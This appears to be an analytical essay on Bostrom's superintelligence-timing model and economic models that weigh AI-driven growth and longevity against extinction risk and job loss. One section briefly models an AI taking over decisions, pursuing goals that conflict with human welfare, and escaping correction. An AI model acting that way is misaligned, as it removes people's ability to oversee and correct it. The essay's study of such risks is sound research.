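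The 97% figure is the risk at which launching today stops being better than never launching. Hardly anyone faces that choice, because people can also wait while researchers make the system safer.

### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed fraction each year. If that fraction is 10% (a continuous rate λ of about 0.105) and the risk is now 20%, waiting a year lowers the risk by about two percentage points. People gain about 30 years of life expectancy from the lower risk, plus the year itself. But 2.5% of them die before the launch, and each loses an 80% chance of 1,400 years, which lowers average life expectancy by 28 years. Waiting is slightly better. At a risk of 15%, the gain from waiting falls to about 23 years and the loss rises to about 30, so launching is better.

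The gain and the loss are equal when the risk is

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + λ)

With death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, *p*\* is about 19%. A starting risk *p*₀ takes ln(*p*₀/*p*\*)/λ years to fall to that level, which is 0.7 years from 20% and 9.4 years from 50%. Both figures match the table in the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted on the online forum LessWrong, but a commenter there found one entry that doesn't match the formula. For a starting risk of 95% and safety progress of 1% a year, the table gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

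Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate speed. If safety improves very fast, a year or two is enough. If it hardly improves, waiting achieves little while people go on dying. With no safety progress at all, the best choice is to launch immediately even at a 95% risk, because a 5% chance of 1,400 years of life gives an expected 70 years, and people have only 40 left without a launch.

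Bostrom then makes the people in the model more realistic. Many people care less about years in the distant future, so he discounts later years by 3% annually. He also assumes that life after the launch is twice as good. Finally, he treats ten extra years as worth more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. The table shows the best wait when risk falls by 10% a year. Each row adds an assumption to those in the row above.

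| Model | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years discounted by 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life afterwards twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| Aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting makes people more patient here because it reduces the value of the later centuries. When life after the launch would be much better, discounting makes them less patient, because a delay postpones the better life. But even if life after the launch were infinitely good, people in this example should still wait whenever the risk was above 34%, because waiting would raise their chance of reaching it.

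Bostrom assumes mild risk aversion, based on studies of how people value extra years of life. Without discounting, someone this risk-averse with 40 years left would accept a coin toss between dying today and living another 102 years. Many people would refuse that bet, and they should want to wait longer than the last row shows.

### A pause once the system exists

In the model so far, a year of waiting is equally useful whenever it comes. Bostrom doubts this, because until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, safety researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Once it exists, they can test AGI itself and use it in their research. He therefore assumes that risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI becomes available, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that.

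If AGI were available today with a 20% risk of killing everyone, these rates would reduce the risk to about 14% after 3.6 months and 10% a year later. With progress then slowing to 5% a year, the best time to launch would be at that point, 1.3 years from now. If the starting risk were 50%, the best pause would be the same length, and the launch would still have a 26% chance of killing everyone.

If AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 20%, the best course under these assumptions would be to skip the five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is a more exact version of the plan, mentioned earlier, to get close to dangerous systems before stopping to do the safety work. The result depends on his guess that early research achieves little. If people would spend the years before AGI learning how to run the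 tests, train the testers and write the rules, skipping those years would make the later pause less useful.

He also models the tests. In his model, the true starting risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The average risk just before the first test is 40%. A pass lowers this average to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. Decision-makers can launch the system early if it keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing.

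Bostrom compares eight scenarios with and without tests. Testing raises expected welfare in all of them, though by less than 4%. It delays the average launch in four scenarios and brings it forward in the other four. So a test before release can be worth having even for people who care only about their own lifespans, but, as Bostrom notes, only if whoever controls the launch is willing to act on the result.

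### The old, the sick and the poor

People's interests conflict in a way the average doesn't show. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and only years of life count, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with ten years left should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left almost 13 years. The younger person has time to wait for the risk to fall, while the older one will probably die first.

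People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a good one. Poor people have both reasons to hurry, because they also tend to die sooner. Populations in poor countries are younger, which narrows the gap in remaining years, but Bostrom finds that the gap doesn't close. If a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off, the interests of the old, the sick and the poor should count for more than they do in an average, and the launch should come sooner. This argument most directly challenges the idea that caring about the worst-off means going slowly.

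But is an 80-year-old worse off than a 20-year-old? Bostrom considers four ways of counting:

- **Years remaining.** The old are worse off because they have less time left, so priority to the worse-off favours an earlier launch.
- **Years already lived.** The old are better off because they have had more life, which favours a later launch.
- **Total years.** In rich countries, people of about 80 can expect the shortest lives overall. The very old have already outlived them, and the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. This favours an earlier launch. In poor countries the effect is unclear, because so many children die young.
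- **A full life of about 70 years.** Someone past 70 has little more to gain, while a young person could lose decades. This favours a much later launch.

He uses an example to reject counting years already lived. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic disease, and both will die at 30 without treatment. There is only one dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to it only because he has lived fewer years.

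Bostrom also rejects the idea of a full life. He thinks people value late years less because those years now bring pain, illness and loneliness, which the new medicine would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to live, but it doesn't fully rebut the view that a 25-year-old has a stronger claim to reach 70 than a 75-year-old has to reach 1,400. On that view, Bostrom's argument from priority supports the opposite conclusion.

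### Barnett's case for acceleration

Bostrom presents his calculation as one consideration among several. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the economy, goes further and favours speeding up AI. He thinks policy should rest mainly on effects over the next few decades, because nobody can predict effects over millions of years. Most people already reason this way about housing, surgery and war.

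The usual reply is that extinction would also prevent an enormous number of future lives. Barnett answers that this is true of an asteroid, which would leave a dead planet, but that an AI able to destroy humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own. He still regards killing eight billion people as a terrible disaster, but he thinks it should be weighed against the lives that AI could save, without also counting trillions of future people who would never be born.

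He would accept a one-year delay that cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one. The figure of 170,000 deaths a day supports both judgments. A one-year delay means about 62 million deaths, fewer than the 800 million that ten percentage points of extinction risk means on average. A ten-year delay means about 620 million deaths, more than the 80 million for one percentage point. These sums favor speed, because they assume that earlier AI would have prevented all of the deaths during the delay.

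Many people would accept that arithmetic and still want to slow down. Barnett's support for acceleration also rests on the claims that extinction is very unlikely and that delay would do little to prevent it. He argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics became safe through use, as people found faults and fixed them. That is a good reason to expect ordinary faults in AI to become rarer, but a weak one for confidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to fix the fault. Learning from accidents also requires someone to record and investigate them, which is itself a safeguard.

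Barnett's answer about an AI civilisation is also open to doubt, because the AIs might have no experiences. He replies that a mind does not have to be biological. Even if he is right, that would be little comfort to parents who want their own grandchildren to live.

### The death rate and the size of the cure

In Bostrom's timing formula, 2.5% of people die each year, because that rate gives people an average of 40 years left to live. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8% of the world's population a year. The real rate is lower because most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. So about a third as many people would die during a short delay as the formula implies. At a death rate of 0.8%, the best wait from a starting risk of 20% is 11 years instead of eight months. The death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, but even at 1% the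 best wait would be almost nine years.

The size of the medical gain matters as much. If the death rate is again 2.5% but success raises remaining life from 40 years to 60 rather than 1,400, the best wait is about 11 years from a starting risk of 20%, and almost 20 years from 50%. The case for hurrying depends on ending ageing almost entirely, and better treatment for cancer and heart disease would not be enough.

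Evidence on AI-designed drugs is encouraging but much more modest. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule, and reported going from the protein to the molecule in about 18 months. In June 2025, *Nature Medicine* published results from a trial with 71 patients. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The trial was too small and short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

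A 2024 review in *Drug Discovery Today* found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety. About 40%, close to the usual rate, had passed the second phase, which tests for signs that a drug works. An industry analysis of drugs from 2011 to 2020 put the average time from first human trial to approval at 10.5 years. So far, AI has saved time mostly before those trials begin. A superintelligence might choose better drugs and need fewer attempts, but doctors would still have to watch patients age to learn whether a treatment stops ageing.

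Slow trials hardly change the best launch date for the average person, because the trials would follow the launch whenever it came. They matter more to the dying patient at the centre of the argument. If she can expect two more years and the cure takes ten, her chance of living to receive it is below 1%. In Bostrom's arithmetic, even that chance is worth nine years of life, because the cure would give her 1,400. But it would be misleading to tell her that a faster launch would probably save her.

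Bostrom agrees that trials would stop advanced AI from quickly lowering death rates before a full launch. He adds that if narrower AI or ordinary research found a treatment for ageing, people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence, perhaps 50 years. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that Bostrom models many rates of safety progress but never estimates how likely such a treatment is. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity had been slow, and that the hope of faster progress was another reason to pause as late as possible.

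### Who gets the treatment

In the model, everyone gets the treatment. Bostrom mostly sets aside the question of who benefits, though he mentions that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others. Suppose a poor person has only a one-in-ten chance of getting the treatment. With 1,400 years at stake, the limit in the yes-or-no test falls from 97% to 77%, so that person still has a strong reason to gamble. If the treatment adds only 20 years, the same one-in-ten chance lowers the limit from 33% to below 5%. Someone with no chance of getting the treatment bears the risk without any benefit, unless AI helps them in some other way.

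Bostrom's argument from priority therefore needs a safeguard on who gets the treatment, such as public provision. Without one, the people whose poverty is supposed to justify the hurry might benefit least from it.

Another commenter, cousin_it, thought the model left out an outcome worse than death, in which a few powerful people might control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Someone replied that the economic reason for servitude disappears once machines do everything better, and cousin_it answered that people also dominate others because they enjoy it. If this outcome has a real chance of happening, people without power have more to lose than the model accounts for.

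### Future people and other things people want

Leaving out future generations changes the best wait by years. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait for people alive today is eight months, which gives them 1,121 years on average, compared with 1,120 if they launch immediately. Waiting five years instead would lower the risk of extinction at launch from 19% to 12% and reduce the average by only about 2%, to 1,094 years. The commenter who found the mistake in the table calculated that giving up 10% of life expectancy would allow a wait of 11 years, which would lower the risk to about 6%.

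An earlier model also suggests how much it matters whom we count. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, concluded that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept higher risks.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared Bostrom's view to that of someone who doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing others. He pointed out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a slim hope of immortality. In the yes-or-no test, any chance of success above 3% would have justified the gamble. A medieval king offered a 5% chance of 1,400 years of life for everyone alive and a 95% chance of universal death should therefore have accepted, and the people alive today would probably never have been born.

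Jan Kulveit, another commenter, objected that the model counts years and quality of life but leaves out much of what living people want, such as for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, and for society to be one they can understand. Bostrom does discuss family, noting that an old woman may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they may want an earlier one for hers. He expects the two effects roughly to cancel. But that argument covers only relatives who are already alive, so the model doesn't count, for example, a couple's hope of having children in 2035.

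Häggström makes a similar complaint. He expects that ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, and that they wouldn't name even 1%. He considers it paternalistic to say that they are confused about their own interests, and he does not want such paternalism applied to a gamble with everyone's life.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, that is, of promoting the bold claim that humanity should hurry and retreating, when challenged, to the modest claim that hurrying follows from a particular set of assumptions. Kulveit expected readers to use the paper in the same way, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view overall, but that it might be part of a better view. He added that working out the consequences of a single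 view is normal in philosophy. His earlier work had done the same for views that count future generations.

That is a fair defence of the calculation, but a weaker defence of how he presents it. The abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), opens by stating that superintelligence is like risky surgery, as though this were true on any view. It mentions a "person-affecting stance" only in the next sentence and doesn't explain the term.

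### From a launch date to a policy

Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. It does give a rough estimate of how much life expectancy a delay would take away, which depends heavily on the risk. With a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, a safeguard that moved the launch from eight months away to twelve would reduce the average person's life expectancy by about ten weeks out of 1,121 years. If the risk were 1%, a one-month delay would reduce it by 2.7 years.

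The same losses from delay apply to any distributive safeguard that slows AI as a side effect. Bostrom mentions taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers.

A real pause could also go wrong. It might come too early, so that people refused to pause again when it mattered. Research might move to less careful countries or to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that progress jumped when the pause ended. Bostrom sees fewer of these dangers when the leading developer uses its lead for extra safety work, because such a pause ends by itself once a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, much shorter than the 1.3 years several of his scenarios call for.

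A longer pause would need a government or an international agreement. Bostrom worries that it might never end, partly because the officials who control the launch can wait with little risk to themselves if they are neither very old nor very sick. By the time that changes, younger officials with the same reason to wait may have replaced them.

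## Economic models that weigh growth against catastrophe

Bostrom's models measure AI's benefits mainly in years of life. Economists who study the same tradeoff usually start with income and ask how large a chance of extinction people should accept for much faster growth. Their answers range from almost none to more than 90%, and one model can produce both extremes depending on a single assumption.

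### Jones's dilemma

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who wants the best for everyone and must decide how long to run a powerful AI. In his main example, each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everybody. Another year is worth it as long as

*g* > *δ* × *v*

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk, and *v* is the value of a year of life, counted in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of an average American's life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. The first year of AI then gains 10% and loses 1% × 6, or 6%, and the planner switches it on. But *v* rises as people get richer, because extra purchases matter less to them and they still have only one life to lose. When *v* reaches 10, the planner stops.

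How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At a curvature of 1 (log utility), doubling someone's consumption halves the value of another dollar to them. At 2 it cuts that value to a quarter, and at 3 to an eighth. With log utility, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total extinction risk is 4%.

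If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never switches the AI on under any of these curvatures, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". So with log utility, a difference in risk that nobody could measure changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none.

### What another dollar is worth

A one-off gamble shows why curvature matters so much. Suppose an AI will multiply everyone's consumption *c* by *k* if it works, and will kill everyone with probability *d*. The gamble is worth taking if

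(1 − *d*) × *u*(*kc*) > *u*(*c*)

where *u* is utility, or how good life is at a given level of consumption, and death counts as zero. Setting *u* to 6 at today's average consumption, with *c* = 1, matches Jones's value for a year of life. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Curvature | Consumption doubles | Tenfold gain | Hundredfold gain | Unlimited gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11% | 36% | 62% | Anything below 100% |
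| 1 (log) | 10% | 28% | 43% | Anything below 100% |
| 2 | 8% | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 6% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The four rows differ by only a few percentage points if consumption doubles, but they diverge for the enormous gains that enthusiasts expect. Log utility rises from 6 to 8.3 with a tenfold gain and to 10.6 with a hundredfold gain, and it has no upper limit. With a curvature of 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, which stays below 7 however rich people become. Today's utility of 6 is already six-sevenths of that limit, so no gain in consumption justifies a risk of more than one in seven.

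Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, prefer a curvature above 1 and report that most estimates of individual risk aversion are also above 1. Jones also finds lower values unappealing, because they would let a planner accept almost certain extinction for a small chance of infinite wealth.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cites contrary evidence in his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. Studies find that when income rises by 1%, the value people put on their own lives rises by about 0.5% to 1%. In Jones's model, this implies a curvature of only 0.3 to 0.8. A curvature of 2 would require the value of life to rise more than twice as fast as income.

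The two kinds of evidence therefore support opposite policies when the potential gains are very large. Neither is much help in judging life at a hundred times today's consumption, because nobody has observed ordinary people living at that level. Anyone who says that AI's promised wealth obviously justifies a 30% risk is guessing how much that wealth would improve people's lives.

### Longer lives

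Money loses value as people get more of it, but extra years of life may not. Jones's second model allows for this. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The danger is now a single risk at the start. Jones's limits on that risk are:

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
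|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a curvature of 2, infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%, half the limit in the one-off gamble, because people would have become richer without AI anyway. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to about 30%. Most of that increase comes from longer lives. Jones discounts future utility by 1% a year, and death removes another 1% a year, so a life is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of today's utility. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67 years, which would justify any risk below 25% even if nobody got richer.

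Jones's income model therefore gives a similar result to Bostrom's. If utility has a curvature of 2 or more, the case for taking large risks depends on medical advances, and higher income adds little to it.

Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If Jones gives later years more weight and leaves the death rate unchanged, the limit for infinite consumption at a curvature of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91%, partly because he holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In another version, where a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans, a planner who doesn't discount the future accepts a risk of up to 50%.

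Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Tom Houlden added it in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found that some pause was best in certain cases.

### What a safer AI is worth

Jones next asked how much a country should spend on making AI safer if companies are going to build it anyway. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) starts from the value of roughly $10 million that American agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. Such figures reflect how much money people want in return for taking small risks. If 10,000 workers each ask for $1,000 to face a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, one of them is expected to die, and together they are asking for $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American,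 more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000.

Jones compares this with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP), mostly by staying at home and doing less business, in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones concedes that nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

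In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best amount to spend in this case is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values for the risk, the value of a life and the effectiveness of spending. The best amount was at least 1% of GDP a year in 65% of them, and the average was 8.1%. In a third of them the best amount was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. These figures give no weight to future generations.

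The percentages look much too high, however, because the March 2025 version of the paper seems to mix up its units. Jones values removing the avoidable half of the risk at 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that half. The equation counts a decade's spending as one unit of consumption but values life in single years of consumption. Dividing the value of life by ten puts both on the same scale, and the best amount to spend in the baseline case falls to zero.

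After that correction, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is at least about 2.4%. The optimal amount is 8.3% of GDP a year at a 5% risk and the original 15.8% at a 10% risk. AI researchers in a large survey that Jones cites gave median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If those estimates are right, very large spending on safety is still justified. It is not justified at the 1% risk that Jones chose to be cautious, and the share of simulations that support spending 1% of GDP must be lower than 65%.

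Lashkari doubted the survey too, because people tend to pull extreme probabilities towards the middle and the wording of a question can change the answer. He also thought Covid was a poor guide, because it was plainly killing people and the losses from fighting it were easy to count. Climate change might be a better comparison. He cites an estimate that the United States spends 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting or preventing it.

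Jones treats safety as something a country can buy while AI development continues as before. Lashkari's most useful objection for a dispute about safeguards is that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect development. A laboratory can hire more safety researchers without delaying a product, but a rule requiring it to act on their findings may well delay one.

### Whether growth can buy safety

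*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the most developed formal case that progress itself produces safety. It begins with dangers that last as long as a technology exists, such as the yearly chance of nuclear war. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology that carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 4.9% if this takes 50 years and about 2.5% if it takes 25. Stopping partway is worst, because the risk then continues every year until a catastrophe happens.

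That reasoning helps only if a safer stage lies ahead. Their second step gives a reason to expect one. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. In the model, the yearly risk is

*δ* = *δ̄* × *A*^α × *x*^β

where *δ̄* is a constant, *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. The rest goes on safety, whether through spending or through bans on dangerous but profitable methods. Better technology raises the risk, and a lower *x* reduces it. A poor society leaves *x* at 1 and lets the risk climb. Past a certain level of wealth it starts to cut *x*, and if the curvature of utility is above 1 the risk eventually falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after a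 similar pattern that some of them found in pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds the general idea consistent with the way richer societies spend more on health.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1% today, growth is 2%, and humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This gain is small enough that a 1.1% chance of catastrophe from the jump itself would cancel it.

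Advocates of faster AI have adopted this argument. *AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, finishing them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to danger. This holds if the danger comes from the time between steps. If it comes from the steps themselves, such as switching on a new kind of system, hurrying doesn't avoid it, because all ten steps still have to happen. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speed has an ambiguous effect on this second kind of risk. Faster development can raise the total risk if steps taken close together are more dangerous than steps taken one at a time.

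These models also assume that governments respond as a wise planner would. In one example, where dangerous technology speeds up but safety tools keep to their old timetable, the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that getting richer does not remove that fear. Another reader, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, thought the argument might fail for advanced AI, where the peak in risk could be very high, and suggested spending more on safety while leaving growth alone. The model does not cover that option because it speeds up all technology equally.

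Even if the model is right, it does not support weaker safety rules. In the long run of the main example, consumption grows only 40% as fast as technology, because people give up an ever larger share of potential consumption for safety. Growth leads to safety by making people willing to accept very strict safeguards, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner say themselves. They add that their paper gives no reason to agree with Andreessen's manifesto if it means that safeguards should never be strict. In their December 2025 version, they report that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This counts against halting technology altogether, but not against testing a particular AI system before release.

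### Waiting to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models people who learn the odds of disaster over time, whereas Jones's planner knows them from the start. Each part of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one such as AI. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some of the industries that have switched will then be unable to go back. Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. In the paper's numerical example, that chance starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. The estimate falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40 years.

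The best plan is to adopt AI first where it could do the least harm, and to extend its use as confidence grows. An office might use AI to draft letters now, while electricity grid operators wait.

In the example from the 2023 working paper, faster progress is a reason for more caution, contrary to what the argument for speed assumes. If the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, society should take about 40 years to adopt it everywhere. If it adds 1.8 points, society should take almost 60. One reason is that a technology that improves faster also does more damage when it goes wrong. Another is that when the future is likely to be very rich, delaying it for a few years loses only a small part of it, while an irreversible disaster could ruin much of it.

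The result depends on strong assumptions. The damage from a disaster must exceed the technology's benefits and grow in proportion to the technology's power. In industries where the harm would be smaller than the benefit, faster improvement can justify faster adoption. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however little they use the technology, so they learn as much by waiting as by using it. If people learn mainly from use, as Barnett says they did with aircraft and lifts, they would learn little during a complete halt. Trying AI in a few low-risk industries would then make more sense, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest studying such experiments.

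In this model, unregulated companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the harm. AI-written disinformation, for example, could damage a democracy and still make money for a social media platform. A tax on each industry's use of AI could correct this, but setting it would take detailed knowledge of the harms. A cruder option is to ban AI in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds instead that making companies pay after harm occurs often works better than restricting them beforehand. Liability could suit a faulty medical program, but it can't deter a disaster that would cause far more damage than the company could pay for, or leave nobody to sue.

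### When an AI makes the decisions

In all these models people, or a planner acting for them, remain in charge. Growiec and Prettner consider what happens if AI takes over the main decisions, perhaps because firms and governments that keep slow humans involved lose to those that don't. They break the risk into steps. If *p*₁ is the chance that people build AI able to do all valuable work, *p*₂ the chance that it then takes over, *p*₃ the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare, and *p*₄ the chance that an AI with good goals later goes wrong and nobody can correct it, the chance of doom is

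*p*₁ × *p*₂ × (*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄)

If each were 50%, the answer would be about 19%. Among safeguards, testing might lower *p*₃, and keeping people able to overrule the system might lower *p*₂ and *p*₄.

This possibility weakens the hope that growth will buy safety. A rich society spends more on safety because people notice the danger and decide to act. An AI whose goals became fixed before the danger appeared might keep expanding the economy while the risk mounted, and extinction would eventually become certain. Growiec and Prettner find that, with a curvature above 1, a planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk and might prefer never to build such an AI if some risk remained. With a curvature of 1 or less, the planner may accept the gamble but would still pay heavily to make it safer.

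They doubt that anyone like this planner will make the choice. It may fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest that they are unusually willing to take risks and who may feel that competitors leave them no alternative.

The models lead to different policy conclusions mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how much wealth improves life, whether danger comes from having a technology or from creating it, whether people learn anything by waiting, and whether anyone will act on what they learn. Most of the models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones notes that many people feel the first is worse, and if they are right, his limits on acceptable risk are too high.

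### One person standing in for everyone

The calculations above mostly use a single typical person, so they don't show who gains and who loses. Jones, like Bostrom, concludes that poor people should be more willing to gamble, in his case because extra consumption is worth more to them. With a curvature of 2 and a tenfold gain, the highest acceptable risk in the one-off gamble is 26% for someone living on $20,000 a year, 13% for someone on $40,000 and less than 3% for someone on $200,000.

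The poor person's figure deserves little weight. At that curvature, utility reaches zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that, and the formula implies that they would be no worse off dead. Valuing a life at $10 million has a related defect. If the value of a life rises in proportion to income, the life of someone with a fiftieth of an American's income is worth $200,000, so a worldwide sum would count mostly the deaths of the rich.

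The typical person in the model also receives the typical gain, but real people may not. Suppose ten people each consume 1 unit, and AI raises their total consumption from 10 to 100. If the new total is split equally, the highest risk worth taking at a curvature of 2 is 13%. If one person gets the whole increase and the other nine gain nothing, average utility rises only from 6 to 6.1, and the limit falls to 1.6%. With log utility, the limit falls from 28% to 7%. A Rawlsian planner would accept no risk in the unequal case, because the worst-off people gain nothing.

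A dividend that shared the gain equally would bring the limit back to 13%. In this example, strong redistribution makes a riskier AI worth building, so anyone who wants weaker safety rules has a reason to strengthen the dividend first.

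## Economic models of who receives the gains

Without a dividend, people who own little will share in AI's gains mainly through their wages. Suppose a country's output doubles from 100 to 200, after inflation, while the labour share falls from 60% to 25%. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers as pay. The rest goes to people who own companies, land and machines. Total wages fall from 60 to 50, although the country is twice as rich. Workers break even only if the labour share stays at 30% or above. In general, their total pay falls when

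*G* × *s*₁ < *s*₀

where *G* is new output divided by old output, and *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the labour shares before and after. A transfer of 10, or 5% of the new output, would make up the workers' loss and still leave owners with 140, compared with 40 before.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled the American economy up to 2030 for Anthropic. In the most extreme of their three scenarios, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work. Output is 32% higher and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Since 1.32 × 0.45 is about 0.60, workers' total pay hardly changes. But unemployment reaches nearly 12% and white-collar employment falls by more than 20%, so some workers lose a great deal while others gain. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the model calculates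 output without accounting for whether people can afford to buy it.

### When machines can do most of the work

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses a simpler model that helps explain why the labour share might fall so far. It divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a certain computing requirement, which rises as computers improve. Output needs all the tasks, so doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another.

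Automation then affects wages in two ways. Cheap machines make the whole economy more productive, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. But displaced workers also crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. Labour stays scarce only while

*K* / *L* > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where *K* is the stock of machines, *L* is the number of workers and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. Beyond that point there are more workers than the human-only tasks can use. Some have to compete with machines directly, and everybody's wage falls to what a machine would earn for the same work.

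The paper's simulations start with a capital-to-labour ratio (*K*/*L*) of 4.6 and machines that can do 61% of tasks. If nobody built any more machines, labour would stop being scarce when machines could do 82% of tasks, and the wage would then be 64% lower than at the start. In the model, wages can therefore collapse before machines can do every task.

Investment counteracts automation, because extra machines make workers scarce again. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation, and they simulate four versions of it.

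| Scenario | Tasks that machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grow by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Many at once, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

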